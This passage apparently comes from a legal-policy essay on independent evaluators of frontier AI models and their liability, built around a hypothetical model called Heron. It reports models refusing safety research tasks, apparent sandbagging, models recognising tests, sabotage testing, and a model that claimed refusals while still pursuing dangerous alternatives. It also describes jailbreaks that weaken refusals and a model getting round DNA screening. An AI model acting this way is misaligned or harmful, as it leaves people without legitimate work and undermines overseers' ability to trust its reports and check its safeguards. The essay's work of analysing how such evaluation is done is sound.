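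Evaluators also need to test more than one version of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that asks the model to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. A "railfree" version, without filters or trained refusals, reliably found a known way round one commercial screening program, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient. The launch candidate refused the task. Testing only that version would not have shown what the model could do if somebody got past the refusal.

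Safeguards may not be ready to test before release. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. In that assessment, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. If OpenAI had asked SecureBio before that release to vouch that the safeguards blocked nearly everything, SecureBio would have had no test of its own to support the claim.

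Automated tests miss some failures that people find. For its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) had three biologists question the model for about 22 hours in total. They could sometimes weaken its refusals by giving a request a harmless-sounding purpose. SecureBio stated that it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It could therefore report how the model usually behaved, but not how well the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

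No evaluator has a reliable way to assess a model that recognises it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by WFAE that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can help an evaluator tell real inability from apparent underperformance, but an evaluator cannot assume that the reasoning is complete. A duty of reasonable care could require the evaluator to look for signs of test recognition and report them, but not to rule out test recognition altogether.

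An evaluator has reason to word its findings cautiously. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They reported "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, a narrower claim than that the models would never sabotage research. They also disclosed that two of the models often refused to take part in safety-relevant research tasks, so readers could see that the tests had not gone entirely smoothly.

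### A result that looks too good

Calder's claim that Heron refused all 300 requests should make the evaluator suspicious, since even the best models in SecureBio's refusal test don't refuse every request. WorldCom's cost ratio was a red flag for a similar reason. Calder may have built better safeguards or used easier requests, but the evaluator now has to find out.

The evaluator asks for all 300 replies and reads them. Calder's grading program counted any reply that began with an apology as a refusal. Nine of these were error messages with an apology for a lost connection. In six others, Heron apologised and then answered most of the question. The evaluator learns that the claim is false by checking it against the company's own records, which the BarChris underwriters failed to do.

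In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original dangerous goal. In another task, it partly or completely refused 23 percent of the time, but in those cases it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A grader that only counted refusals would have marked these replies as safe.

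Calder fixes its grading program and strengthens Heron's safeguards. The evaluator must now test again with new requests, because Calder could have corrected only Heron's answers to the old ones. For a related reason, SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on questions that outsiders have seen. A large gap suggests that the model has learned the test. The evaluator writes 300 new requests, reads the replies, and finds no failures.

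### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose that Heron fails on a fraction p of such requests, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians usually look for the largest p that would still produce a clean run at least 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

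The result is a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent. If Heron's true failure rate were higher, 300 trials would all pass less than one time in twenty. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but cannot tell whether it is zero, one in a million or one in 150.

At a rate of 1 percent, 10 million requests of the same kind would produce 100,000 failures. To lower the bound to 100 failures in 10 million, the evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A computer could send that many requests, but someone would have to write ones that differed in substance and then grade the replies reliably. SecureBio's refusal test has 542 requests, including the harmless ones.

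The bound also depends on two assumptions that a real test rarely satisfies. The first is that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, Heron might treat all ten versions alike, and the test would provide little more information than 30 trials. The upper bound would then be nearly 10 percent. The second assumption is that the requests resemble real use. A criminal tries different wordings until one works, then reuses it and perhaps shares it. Heron could refuse all 300 of the evaluator's requests and still fail every time somebody used that wording.

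A failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run, so evaluators can more easily show that a developer's safety claim is false than certify that it is true. The six helpful replies were enough to disprove Calder's claim, whatever the other 294 contained.

### Trust, the final version and the report

The evaluator cannot check everything, so it has to choose what to accept on Calder's word. A reasonable rule would be to weigh the effort of checking a statement against the harm if it is false, allowing for the developer's interest in the answer. The safety committee's minutes take an hour to read and might show that the committee met on Tuesday and received the test results on Thursday, which would make the claim about its review false. Finding out whether Calder has secretly trained another model could take months and might not succeed.

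Even careful evaluators take important facts on trust. SecureBio tested several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". This wording makes clear that SecureBio was relying on what it had been told. No independent expert certifies a developer's statement about which version it will release, as an accountant would certify financial accounts. An evaluator that relies on such a statement should therefore at least get it in writing from a named executive.

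The evaluator also needs to repeat its main checks just before release, because a model can behave differently when the system around it changes. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The developer might rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, connect the model to a search engine, or send some users' requests to a different model. SecureBio had a similar problem when it compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor. The older model had its safety filters on and the newer one had them off, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests in use.

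Calder adds web search to Heron the evening before release. The evaluator should rerun its 300 requests through the service customers will use. If it has time for only 100 and finds no failures, the upper bound on the final version's failure rate is about 3 percent, and the evaluator should report that figure instead of the 1 percent from the earlier test. If Calder allows no rerun, the evaluator can vouch only for the version without search.

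The last step is to report the scope and limits of the work. For Heron, the evaluator would give the dates, the versions, the kinds of request, the number of trials and the upper bound. It would state that it did not systematically attempt jailbreaks and that it relied on Calder to identify the release version. It should also correct the false claim if Calder does not, although its contract may prevent it from publishing anything.

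Developers' own reports often leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of them with a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. An outsider cannot tell from such incomplete reports whether the tests were good or poor.

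Common standards are starting to appear. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the EU. UK AISI describes it as the network's first such guidance and reports that members were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

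### What each Assurance Level lets an evaluator vouch for

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) link the conclusion an evaluator may draw to the work it has done. The table applies them to Calder. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Time, access and cost | What the evaluator could vouch for | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months. Black-box testing of several versions and some internal papers. $300,000 to $600,000. | It found no evidence in three weeks of testing that Heron can reliably help with the dangerous tasks it tried. | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, gaps between Calder's papers and its practice, and any deliberate concealment |
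| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least. Grey-box access, decision records and interviews across the company. $1 million or more. | It reproduced a sample of Calder's tests, and Calder followed its approval procedure for this release. | Problems outside the sample, secret training and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision. Several million dollars a year. | Calder has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself, or collusion between several parties |
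| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Several independent teams, checks of the computer hardware and surprise inspections. Several million dollars a year. | Calder has kept to agreed limits on its models, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Heron's evaluator had six days, so its work falls short even of AAL-1, which typically takes a few weeks. It did read Calder's test replies and committee minutes, which is closer to AAL-2, but AAL-2 takes months, and reading a few records does not make up for the difference. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries' standards would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor would use a statistical signature of the model's behaviour to check that the tested and released models match, instead of taking Calder's word for it.

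In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very uncertain about both dates. Courts could not reasonably expect work at either of those levels before the methods exist.

A court could use the levels to judge whether an evaluator had claimed more than it had checked. An evaluator that did competent AAL-1 work and reported an AAL-1 conclusion should not be liable for missing a secret training run. But it would have no reasonable basis for announcing, after the same work, that Calder had followed its safety procedures throughout the company. The weakness is that few customers will know what "limited assurance" means, and many will notice only that an outsider checked the model.

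### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI gatekeepers partly because the concepts they work with are unsettled. Accountants and their clients know what a "going concern" is, but AI researchers disagree about what makes a system fair or explainable, and lawyers and programmers may understand those words differently. New York City requires a bias audit of some automated hiring tools, but the measure it prescribes misses some forms of discrimination, so an auditor could calculate it correctly and still pass a tool that discriminates.

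Langenbucher also points out that AI gatekeepers often have to make forecasts, and that the standard for calling a forecast wrong may emerge only afterwards. Because the rules are vague, lawsuits would be hard to predict and insurance would be expensive. She thinks the usual objections to strict liability apply more strongly to AI: the public expects too much of auditors, and frightened auditors demand too much compliance. A strictly liable evaluator could have to pay for harm from dangers it wasn't asked to examine and lacked the access to find. She adds that new specialist firms lack the reputation of established auditors and law firms and may have reason to be lenient.

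The arguments about forecasts and narrow mandates are strong. If Heron's evaluator had to pay whenever a criminal misused the model, it would be insuring Calder's product after six days with it. The developer built the model, can change it and decides whether to release it, so it can usually prevent the harm more cheaply. The reputation argument is a weaker reason to reject liability, because a firm with no reputation to lose needs some other reason to be careful. It is stronger for a small non-profit that could never pay the damages.

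Unsettled standards are also an argument against negligence liability, perhaps a stronger one than against strict liability, because a court has to decide how much testing was reasonable only in a negligence case. Anyone who prefers a duty of due diligence to strict liability therefore has to explain where the standard of care would come from.

### Building a standard case by case

Courts could start defining due diligence for AI evaluators before the field has settled standards. The judge in BarChris had almost no precedent to follow, but he could see without a complete theory of investigation that somebody should have read the contracts. A court could likewise find an evaluator careless for counting error messages as refusals, even if experts still disagreed about how to measure a model's ability to deceive. Each decision would settle a small point, which evaluators could write into their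 procedures. Courts could also draw on the standards that evaluators and government institutes are now writing.

The process would be slow. BarChris sold its bonds in 1961, and the court ruled in 1968. At that pace, a ruling on a 2026 test would come in 2033 and might concern methods that evaluators had long abandoned, though the duty to read the records would probably still make sense. Most large cases also settle, as WorldCom's did, and other evaluators would learn little from a settlement about what the defendant should have done. Until courts issue the first rulings, cautious evaluators might refuse the work, as the rating agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings.

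If every evaluator accepts a week for testing, courts may come to treat a week as reasonable. But the evaluator still chooses what to conclude, even when the developer sets the timetable. A court could accept that no evaluator would have been given more time and still ask whether a week of testing supported the report's conclusions.

Another answer is to limit the duty to claims of fact and procedure. Heron's evaluator would be answerable if it confirmed that the model had refused all 300 requests without reading the replies, or that the committee had reviewed the results without looking at the minutes, but not for the claim that Heron gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon. Much of Langenbucher's argument would then no longer apply, because a date in the minutes involves no forecast and nobody disputes its meaning. Many of her examples come from audits of fairness and legal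 compliance, where plain facts settle fewer questions.

Developers already present outside assessments as confirmation of their claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes their purpose partly as helping to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". A developer that uses an assessment this way would find it awkward to argue that nobody should expect the evaluator to have checked the facts.

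Separating fact from prediction would still leave problems. A true fact can mislead, as BarChris's figure for repurchased notes did. A reader who learns that Heron refused 300 requests out of 300 may conclude that it always refuses, so the duty would have to cover misleading omissions, including failure to disclose the lack of jailbreak testing. Developers might also respond to the duty by making vaguer claims. Calder could replace the figure of 300 with a claim that Heron has "robust safeguards", which would give the evaluator nothing definite to verify. The evaluator could decline to endorse that claim, but Calder could still publish it.

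The narrower duty also does not cover the claim that matters most to the public, that Heron gives no meaningful help with a weapon. The evaluator would be responsible only for the facts behind that claim, such as whether the tests took place, which version was tested, and what the tests found. If somebody later misused Heron in a way that no competent evaluator would have thought to test, the victims could not recover damages from the evaluator under this duty.

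## Who would be liable today for a wrong audit of an AI model

Suppose Heron's evaluator had been careless. Calder claimed that Heron refused all 300 dangerous biology requests in Calder's own test. The evaluator confirmed this in its report without reading the replies, six of which answered most of the question. Calder published the report with its system card and released Heron. A criminal later used advice from Heron to poison twenty people. A software company that had built a product on Heron had to withdraw the product and lost $3 million, and Calder's shares fell.

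Calder, the software company, the victims and the investors might all try to sue the evaluator. Their claims would depend mostly on the older law on accountants, inspectors and other certifiers, because the new AI laws put nearly all their penalties on developers.

### Calder's own claim

Calder hired the evaluator, so it can sue under the contract. A firm that agrees to check something must ordinarily do so with reasonable skill, and reading the replies was the obvious way to check this claim. But Calder's own grading program miscounted the replies, and Calder already had them in its files, so a court might reduce the damages it receives. If Calder's managers knew that the count was false, Calder might get nothing. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court largely barred claims brought on a company's behalf against outside professionals for failing to stop fraud by the company's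 managers.

The contract may matter more than any of this. It might cap the evaluator's liability at its fee, so an evaluator paid $400,000 could never owe Calder more than that. It might also require Calder to reimburse the evaluator for whatever it has to pay other people. Courts have refused to let companies indemnify the underwriters of their shares in this way, but outside securities law, businesses can usually agree to such terms for ordinary negligence. An evaluator with a full indemnity from a rich developer would lose little money over a careless report.

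A non-profit that tests Heron for free may have agreed only to keep Calder's secrets. To hold the non-profit liable for careless testing, Calder would then have to show that it had a duty outside the contract to test carefully.

### The customer that lost money

The software company's loss is purely financial and it had no contract with the evaluator, so the rules that protected the auditors in *Ultramares* and *Bily* apply to its claim. Section 552 protects only a limited group of intended readers, but a report on a public website is available to everyone.

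The company would have a much better claim if Calder had told the evaluator that it needed the report to win contracts with five large customers, including the company. In New York, the company would also need some conduct by the evaluator linking them, such as a meeting between the two about the results.

Section 552 applies to people who supply information in the course of their business or profession, or who have another financial interest in the transaction. A commercial evaluator clearly qualifies. A non-profit that charges nothing could argue that it doesn't, but a court might find that testing models is its profession even if no one pays.

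The company must also show that it relied on the report, meaning that someone there read it, or at least a summary, and chose Heron partly because of it. The claim also depends on the report's wording. "Heron refused all 300 requests" is a statement of fact that turned out to be false. If the evaluator had written that Calder reported 300 refusals and that the evaluator had not checked the count, the company could hardly complain that the evaluator had misled it.

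### The people who were poisoned

Because the victims suffered physical harm, section 324A gives them a better chance, even if they had never heard of the evaluator. One way to use it is to show that Calder relied on the evaluator's work. This would be fairly easy if Calder's safety policy forbade releasing a model without a satisfactory outside report, but hard if Calder found the report useful and would have released Heron without it. A developer that gives its evaluator real power over a release therefore makes the evaluator easier to sue.

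The victims might argue instead that the evaluator had taken over Calder's duty to the public. Many courts would reject this argument, because Calder had its own safety staff and the evaluator only supplemented their work.

American courts often hold people responsible for failing to prevent a crime when the risk of that crime was the reason for the precaution. Calder commissioned this check because criminals might misuse Heron, so the evaluator's defence that a criminal did the poisoning would be weaker than it sounds.

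The victims' hardest task is to prove that a careful audit would have saved them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95 percent chance that reading the replies would have exposed the problem, a 70 percent chance that Calder would then have fixed it before release, and a 70 percent chance that the criminal would have failed without Heron's help. Every step is more likely than not. But if the figures for the later steps assume that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all three is

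0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47

The victims normally have to persuade a court that the audit would probably have prevented the harm, and 47 percent falls just short. But juries don't usually multiply probabilities, so a jury that found each step convincing might well decide for the victims. The evaluator's lawyers would focus on whichever step looked weakest, perhaps by showing that the criminal could have used another company's model.

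Outside the United States, the result is hard to predict with confidence, since French and German courts disagreed about the same certifier's work in the PIP litigation.

### Investors and the prospectus

Calder's investors would have their best claim against the evaluator if Calder had quoted it in a prospectus. Section 7 of the Securities Act requires a company to file an expert's written consent if it names the expert as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement, or a report for use in connection with the statement. SEC Rule 436 also requires written consent when the company quotes or summarises an expert's report as such. Once the evaluator has consented, buyers can sue it under Section 11 over the passage attributed to it.

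The evaluator would then need the due diligence defence, which would fail if it had never opened the 300 replies.

The evaluator could owe far more in damages than it earned in fees. Suppose Calder sells $10 billion of shares and the false statement causes a 5 percent fall in their value, so the buyers lose $500 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most basic kind of audit would cost up to $600,000, so the evaluator could owe more than 800 times its fee. The Act's cap on underwriters' damages would not apply to it.

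A court might not treat an AI evaluator as an expert. The test is whether the evaluator's profession gives authority to what it states. AI evaluators have had nothing like accountants' exams and licences, but California is about to start designating some of them as having "demonstrated expertise", which would make it harder for those evaluators to deny that they are experts.

Underwriters would like the prospectus to name the evaluator, because they could then use the reliance defence for that passage. The evaluator has good reason to refuse consent, as the rating agencies did in 2010. The sale could still go ahead, because no rule would require Calder to quote a safety evaluator, and Calder could describe Heron's tests in its own words. SEC staff guidance allows a company to use an outsider's report without mentioning them. The company needs consent only if it includes or summarises the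 report and attributes it to them. Calder, not the evaluator, would then be liable for the description, at least under Section 11.

Section 11 would also apply to any new securities registered by companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Meta, which both build advanced AI models. It would not apply to private sales of shares to large investors, which is how AI start-ups have usually raised money. Those investors would probably sue under Rule 10b-5 and have to prove scienter. An evaluator that confirmed a test without looking at the results might have been reckless enough to meet that standard. But it could argue that it was writing about biology for safety researchers, not in connection with a sale of shares.

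### Where the law now requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

From January 1, 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, which includes following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because this audit is annual rather than tied to a model's release, an auditor might discover in December, long after customers began using Heron, that Calder had skipped a required safety review in March. Before or at release, Calder would only have to publish summaries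 of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved, and it could report that they weren't involved at all.

The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Twenty poisonings would not meet that threshold, though an auditor might still find that Calder had broken its own framework.

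New York nearly had an audit requirement too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill required large developers to hire outside auditors but the final version did not. Accounts differ on when the requirement was dropped. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, states that the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required annual audits, and that it was unclear whether the amendments she had agreed with legislators would keep them. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the audits and requires developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

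A bill introduced in May in the New York State Senate (2026) would bring back an annual check by a verifier, who would assess whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The second task is close to an audit of claims, and the Illinois law does not list it separately among what an auditor must report.

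California chose to regulate AI auditors before deciding whether to require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to use these organizations. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors, and from January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit."

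The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of whether Calder had followed the safety framework that California law requires it to publish would probably count. A voluntary test of whether Heron can help a poisoner might not, so an unregistered firm could perhaps keep selling that test.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether to place evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems and whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Members of Congress are considering the Frontier Act, which would require testing.

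The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do so internally. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

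Article 31 of the same Act covers notified bodies, which assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools. A developer does not need a notified body's approval to release a general-purpose model like Heron. The White House Accord, which executives of six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

| Rule | Must the developer have an outside audit? | Who picks the auditor? | What independence does the rule demand? | Who faces a penalty under the rule? |
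|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Freedom from the developer's control, and no fee that depends on the result | The verifier, which can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | No, but whoever does a covered audit must register from 2029 | The law leaves this open | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work | The auditor, which can lose its registration |
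| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | The developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only disclosure of any outside evaluation | The developer | None | The developer, up to the same amounts as in Illinois |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for those that sign, with exceptions | The developer | The evaluator must be independent and qualified | The developer, which the Commission can fine for breaking the AI Act |
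| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Only for some high-risk systems | Usually the developer | Independence from the developer and its competitors, and no consulting that conflicts with it | The notified body, which can lose its status |
| White House Accord | No, though those who signed promised one | The developer | The auditor should be independent | Nobody |

### How independent the auditor has to be

Under almost all these rules, the developer can choose and pay the auditor. California allows its designated verifiers to accept payment "at reasonable market rates", and under AB 1405, reasonable pay does not by itself create a forbidden interest. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. None of these laws prevents a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict with another that meets the same conditions.

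California's rules on individuals are more detailed. An auditor cannot assign someone to a covered audit who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the developer with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may look for a job with the developer while working on its audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also banned people from taking a job with the developer for twelve months after auditing it, but legislators removed that ban. Someone working on an audit can therefore apply to the developer as soon as it ends, and the hope of a job could affect the audit even if nobody mentions it until then.

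Licensed accountants are exempt from AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. This avoids making them meet two sets of standards, but the accounting standards developed around financial work. An accounting firm that uses the exemption must still have people who understand AI models, because its professional code requires competence.

The proposed New York law would limit the developer's choice of verifier more than Illinois does. Until 2029 the developer could pick any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that it could choose only state-accredited verifiers, and the regulator could bar a verifier's employees from working for a developer for some time after leaving the verifier. The verifier would publish the summary of the report, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes both the summary and the redacted report, and must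 also send the redacted report to the state.

The EU has strict rules on consulting by notified bodies, which should stop them from helping to design a system and then assessing their own advice. California's registry law has a similar rule. Illinois has no express rule of this kind, but it requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest in their reports.

### What the new laws change for a lawsuit

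The Illinois law would not help the poisoning victims sue the evaluator directly. It creates no private right to sue, and only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers for breaches such as skipping an audit. But the law does not limit anyone's rights under existing law, and New York's law has similar provisions. The victims could still bring their claim under section 324A, and the software company could still try section 552.

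The audit could indirectly protect the developer. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. If Calder repeated an outside auditor's false finding, it could argue that trusting the auditor was reasonable. That argument would be weak here because Calder had the replies, but much stronger if the auditor had made the mistake using its own tests. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, possibly the evaluator, was responsible for the harm.

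SB 813 deals with lawsuits more directly. In a suit claiming that somebody's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Calder could therefore show a jury its clean audit, and the victims could respond with the replies that nobody had read. Because the provision is about suits against people who develop, modify or use AI, it doesn't clearly protect the evaluator. The law also doesn't create liability merely for failing to meet one of the state's standards.

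AB 1405 could be more useful to someone suing an auditor, even though it has no section on lawsuits by the public. The auditor must give the developer a report that describes the limits of the audit and any material gaps in the evidence or access, along with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its conclusions for at least ten years. If Heron's evaluator had done a covered audit, the victims' lawyers could ask for those documents and might find none showing that anyone had read the replies.

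The auditor's staff may also provide evidence. AB 1405 forbids an auditor from punishing employees who report suspected violations to the Attorney General or through the state's reporting system. An employee who knew that nobody had read Heron's replies could report this, and the auditor could not enforce a duty of silence to prevent it.

Under this law, however, only the developer receives the report, and a customer that never saw it would find it hard to prove reliance. The Illinois rules are better for customers because the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Even so, a claim under section 552 usually fails when the information was published to everyone, unless a court decides that a legally required safety audit has a narrower intended audience. Section 552 also extends the duty to a particular class of people when the law requires someone to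 give information for their benefit. Customers could argue that they qualify, but the Illinois legislature was mainly worried about death, injury and property damage, not customers' lost profits.

Article 31 of the EU Act addresses whether a liable certifier could pay. It requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their country accepts the liability itself or does the assessments. The article sets no minimum sum, and national courts would still decide who could claim, as they did for patients with PIP implants. None of the three American states requires AI evaluators to have insurance. A small evaluator could comply with the California and Illinois laws and still be bankrupted by a large judgment.

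### Should a certificate protect the developer?

An early version of California's SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have protected developers in suits over personal injury or property damage. If the model was certified at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Private certifiers would have worked under plans approved by the state.

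The idea resembles a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set the safety results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has promoted a voluntary version, in which a developer that obtained a certificate from a licensed verifier would receive some protection from lawsuits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

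Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that such verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics, according to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public should accept, and technical experts would determine whether a model met that standard. The practical argument for this is that a legislature could not revise a test written into law every time a new model appeared, while competing verifiers could update theirs. Verifiers would also have a reason to invent better tests if developers or the government rewarded them for it.

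Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost. He mainly compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008. If one agency refused to give a bank's package of loans the highest grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified those agencies too, but a strict agency lost business at once, while any punishment for a lax one would come years later and was unlikely to destroy it. Scholl adds that in Fathom's version, a verifier could not impose a meaningful penalty without cutting off its own income. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could have imposed milder penalties.

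A legal shield would strengthen this pressure. Suppose Calder expects lawsuits over Heron to cost it $50 million, and a certificate would reduce that to $10 million. The certificate is worth $40 million to Calder however good the check was. If one verifier needs three months and might refuse, and another needs a week and rarely does, Calder has a reason to choose the second. The threat of losing its licence might make the second verifier check carefully, but only if the government could detect poor checks before a disaster.

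Scholl doubts that customers would make up for this. The buyer of an AI service may prefer a lenient verifier, since a strict one could delay useful features and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, whereas the buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire could hurt them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the audit bills, argues, however, that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show.

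Scholl's comparison fits the abandoned version of SB 813 better than the law that passed. The legislature removed the presumption, which makes a lenient certificate much less useful to a developer but also makes a strict one less useful. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as a voluntary framework. A developer that already publishes a flattering outside report may see little reason to pay for a state-designated verifier as well, though it might do so to reassure customers or to have something to show a jury.

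### Protecting the evaluator

Evaluators also have reason to want protection from liability. An evaluator that could owe $500 million over a $600,000 job might refuse the work, or accept it only on terms so cautious that its report would be of no use to readers. None of the laws in California, Illinois or New York gives evaluators immunity.

Giving evaluators complete immunity would be risky if the developer were also protected from liability. Under the early version of SB 813, the poisoned victims would have had to overcome a presumption that Calder had been careful. If the evaluator had also been immune, they might have been able to recover damages only from the criminal, even though Calder had the incriminating replies and the evaluator had failed to read them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a conditional safe harbour, designed to protect evaluators while ensuring that someone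 remains liable.

The report that AB 1405 requires offers a starting point for such conditions. A legislature could protect an evaluator that followed recognised standards, disclosed its conflicts and accurately described what it checked and what it took on trust. It could withdraw the protection if the evaluator claimed to have checked something it had not, and keep the developer fully liable in every case. Heron's evaluator would lose its protection because it confirmed a count without reading the replies. If it had written that the count came from Calder and was unverified, it would keep the protection, and the victims could still sue Calder.

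This would encourage honest reports, but not necessarily useful ones. An evaluator could keep the safe harbour's protection by checking almost nothing and accurately disclosing that deep in its report, while Calder announced on its home page that an independent expert had reviewed Heron. It would help to make protection conditional on the evaluator publicly correcting any misleading summary of its work, provided that its contract with the developer allowed it to speak. A legislature could also require minimum checks, such as reading the results of any test that the evaluator confirms.

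## How payment by the audited firm biases an audit

Even an evaluator that qualifies for a safe harbour may want to please the developer that pays it. Factory inspectors, accountants and other private auditors often have the same conflict. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed many studies of such auditors and found that they tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the audited firm, can sell it other services, or face more competition. A rule that removes one of these causes may leave the others in place.

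### Seven channels

The table shows seven ways in which money or a job could influence the evaluator's report on Heron.

| Channel | How it could affect the report on Heron | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fee that depends on the result | Calder pays a bonus for a favourable report | The contract |
| Hope of being rehired | The evaluator softens a finding because it wants to test Calder's next model | Whether strict evaluators lose clients more often, and whether evaluators become stricter when they know the client cannot rehire them |
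| Opinion shopping | Calder approaches several evaluators and uses the most favourable one | A list of everyone Calder approached, and every report it received |
| Consulting sold beside the audit | The evaluator also earns money by advising Calder on its safeguards, and then assesses its own advice | Separate figures for audit and consulting income, to see whether findings become milder as consulting grows |
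| Dependence on one client | The evaluator could not survive without Calder's fees | Calder's share of the income of the firm, and of the team doing the audit |
| Staff who move to the client | A tester hopes that Calder will offer her a job | Employment records, and a comparison of her last reports with those of colleagues who stayed |
| Unconscious bias | A tester sincerely gives Calder the benefit of the doubt | Giving the same evidence to testers who believe they work for someone else |

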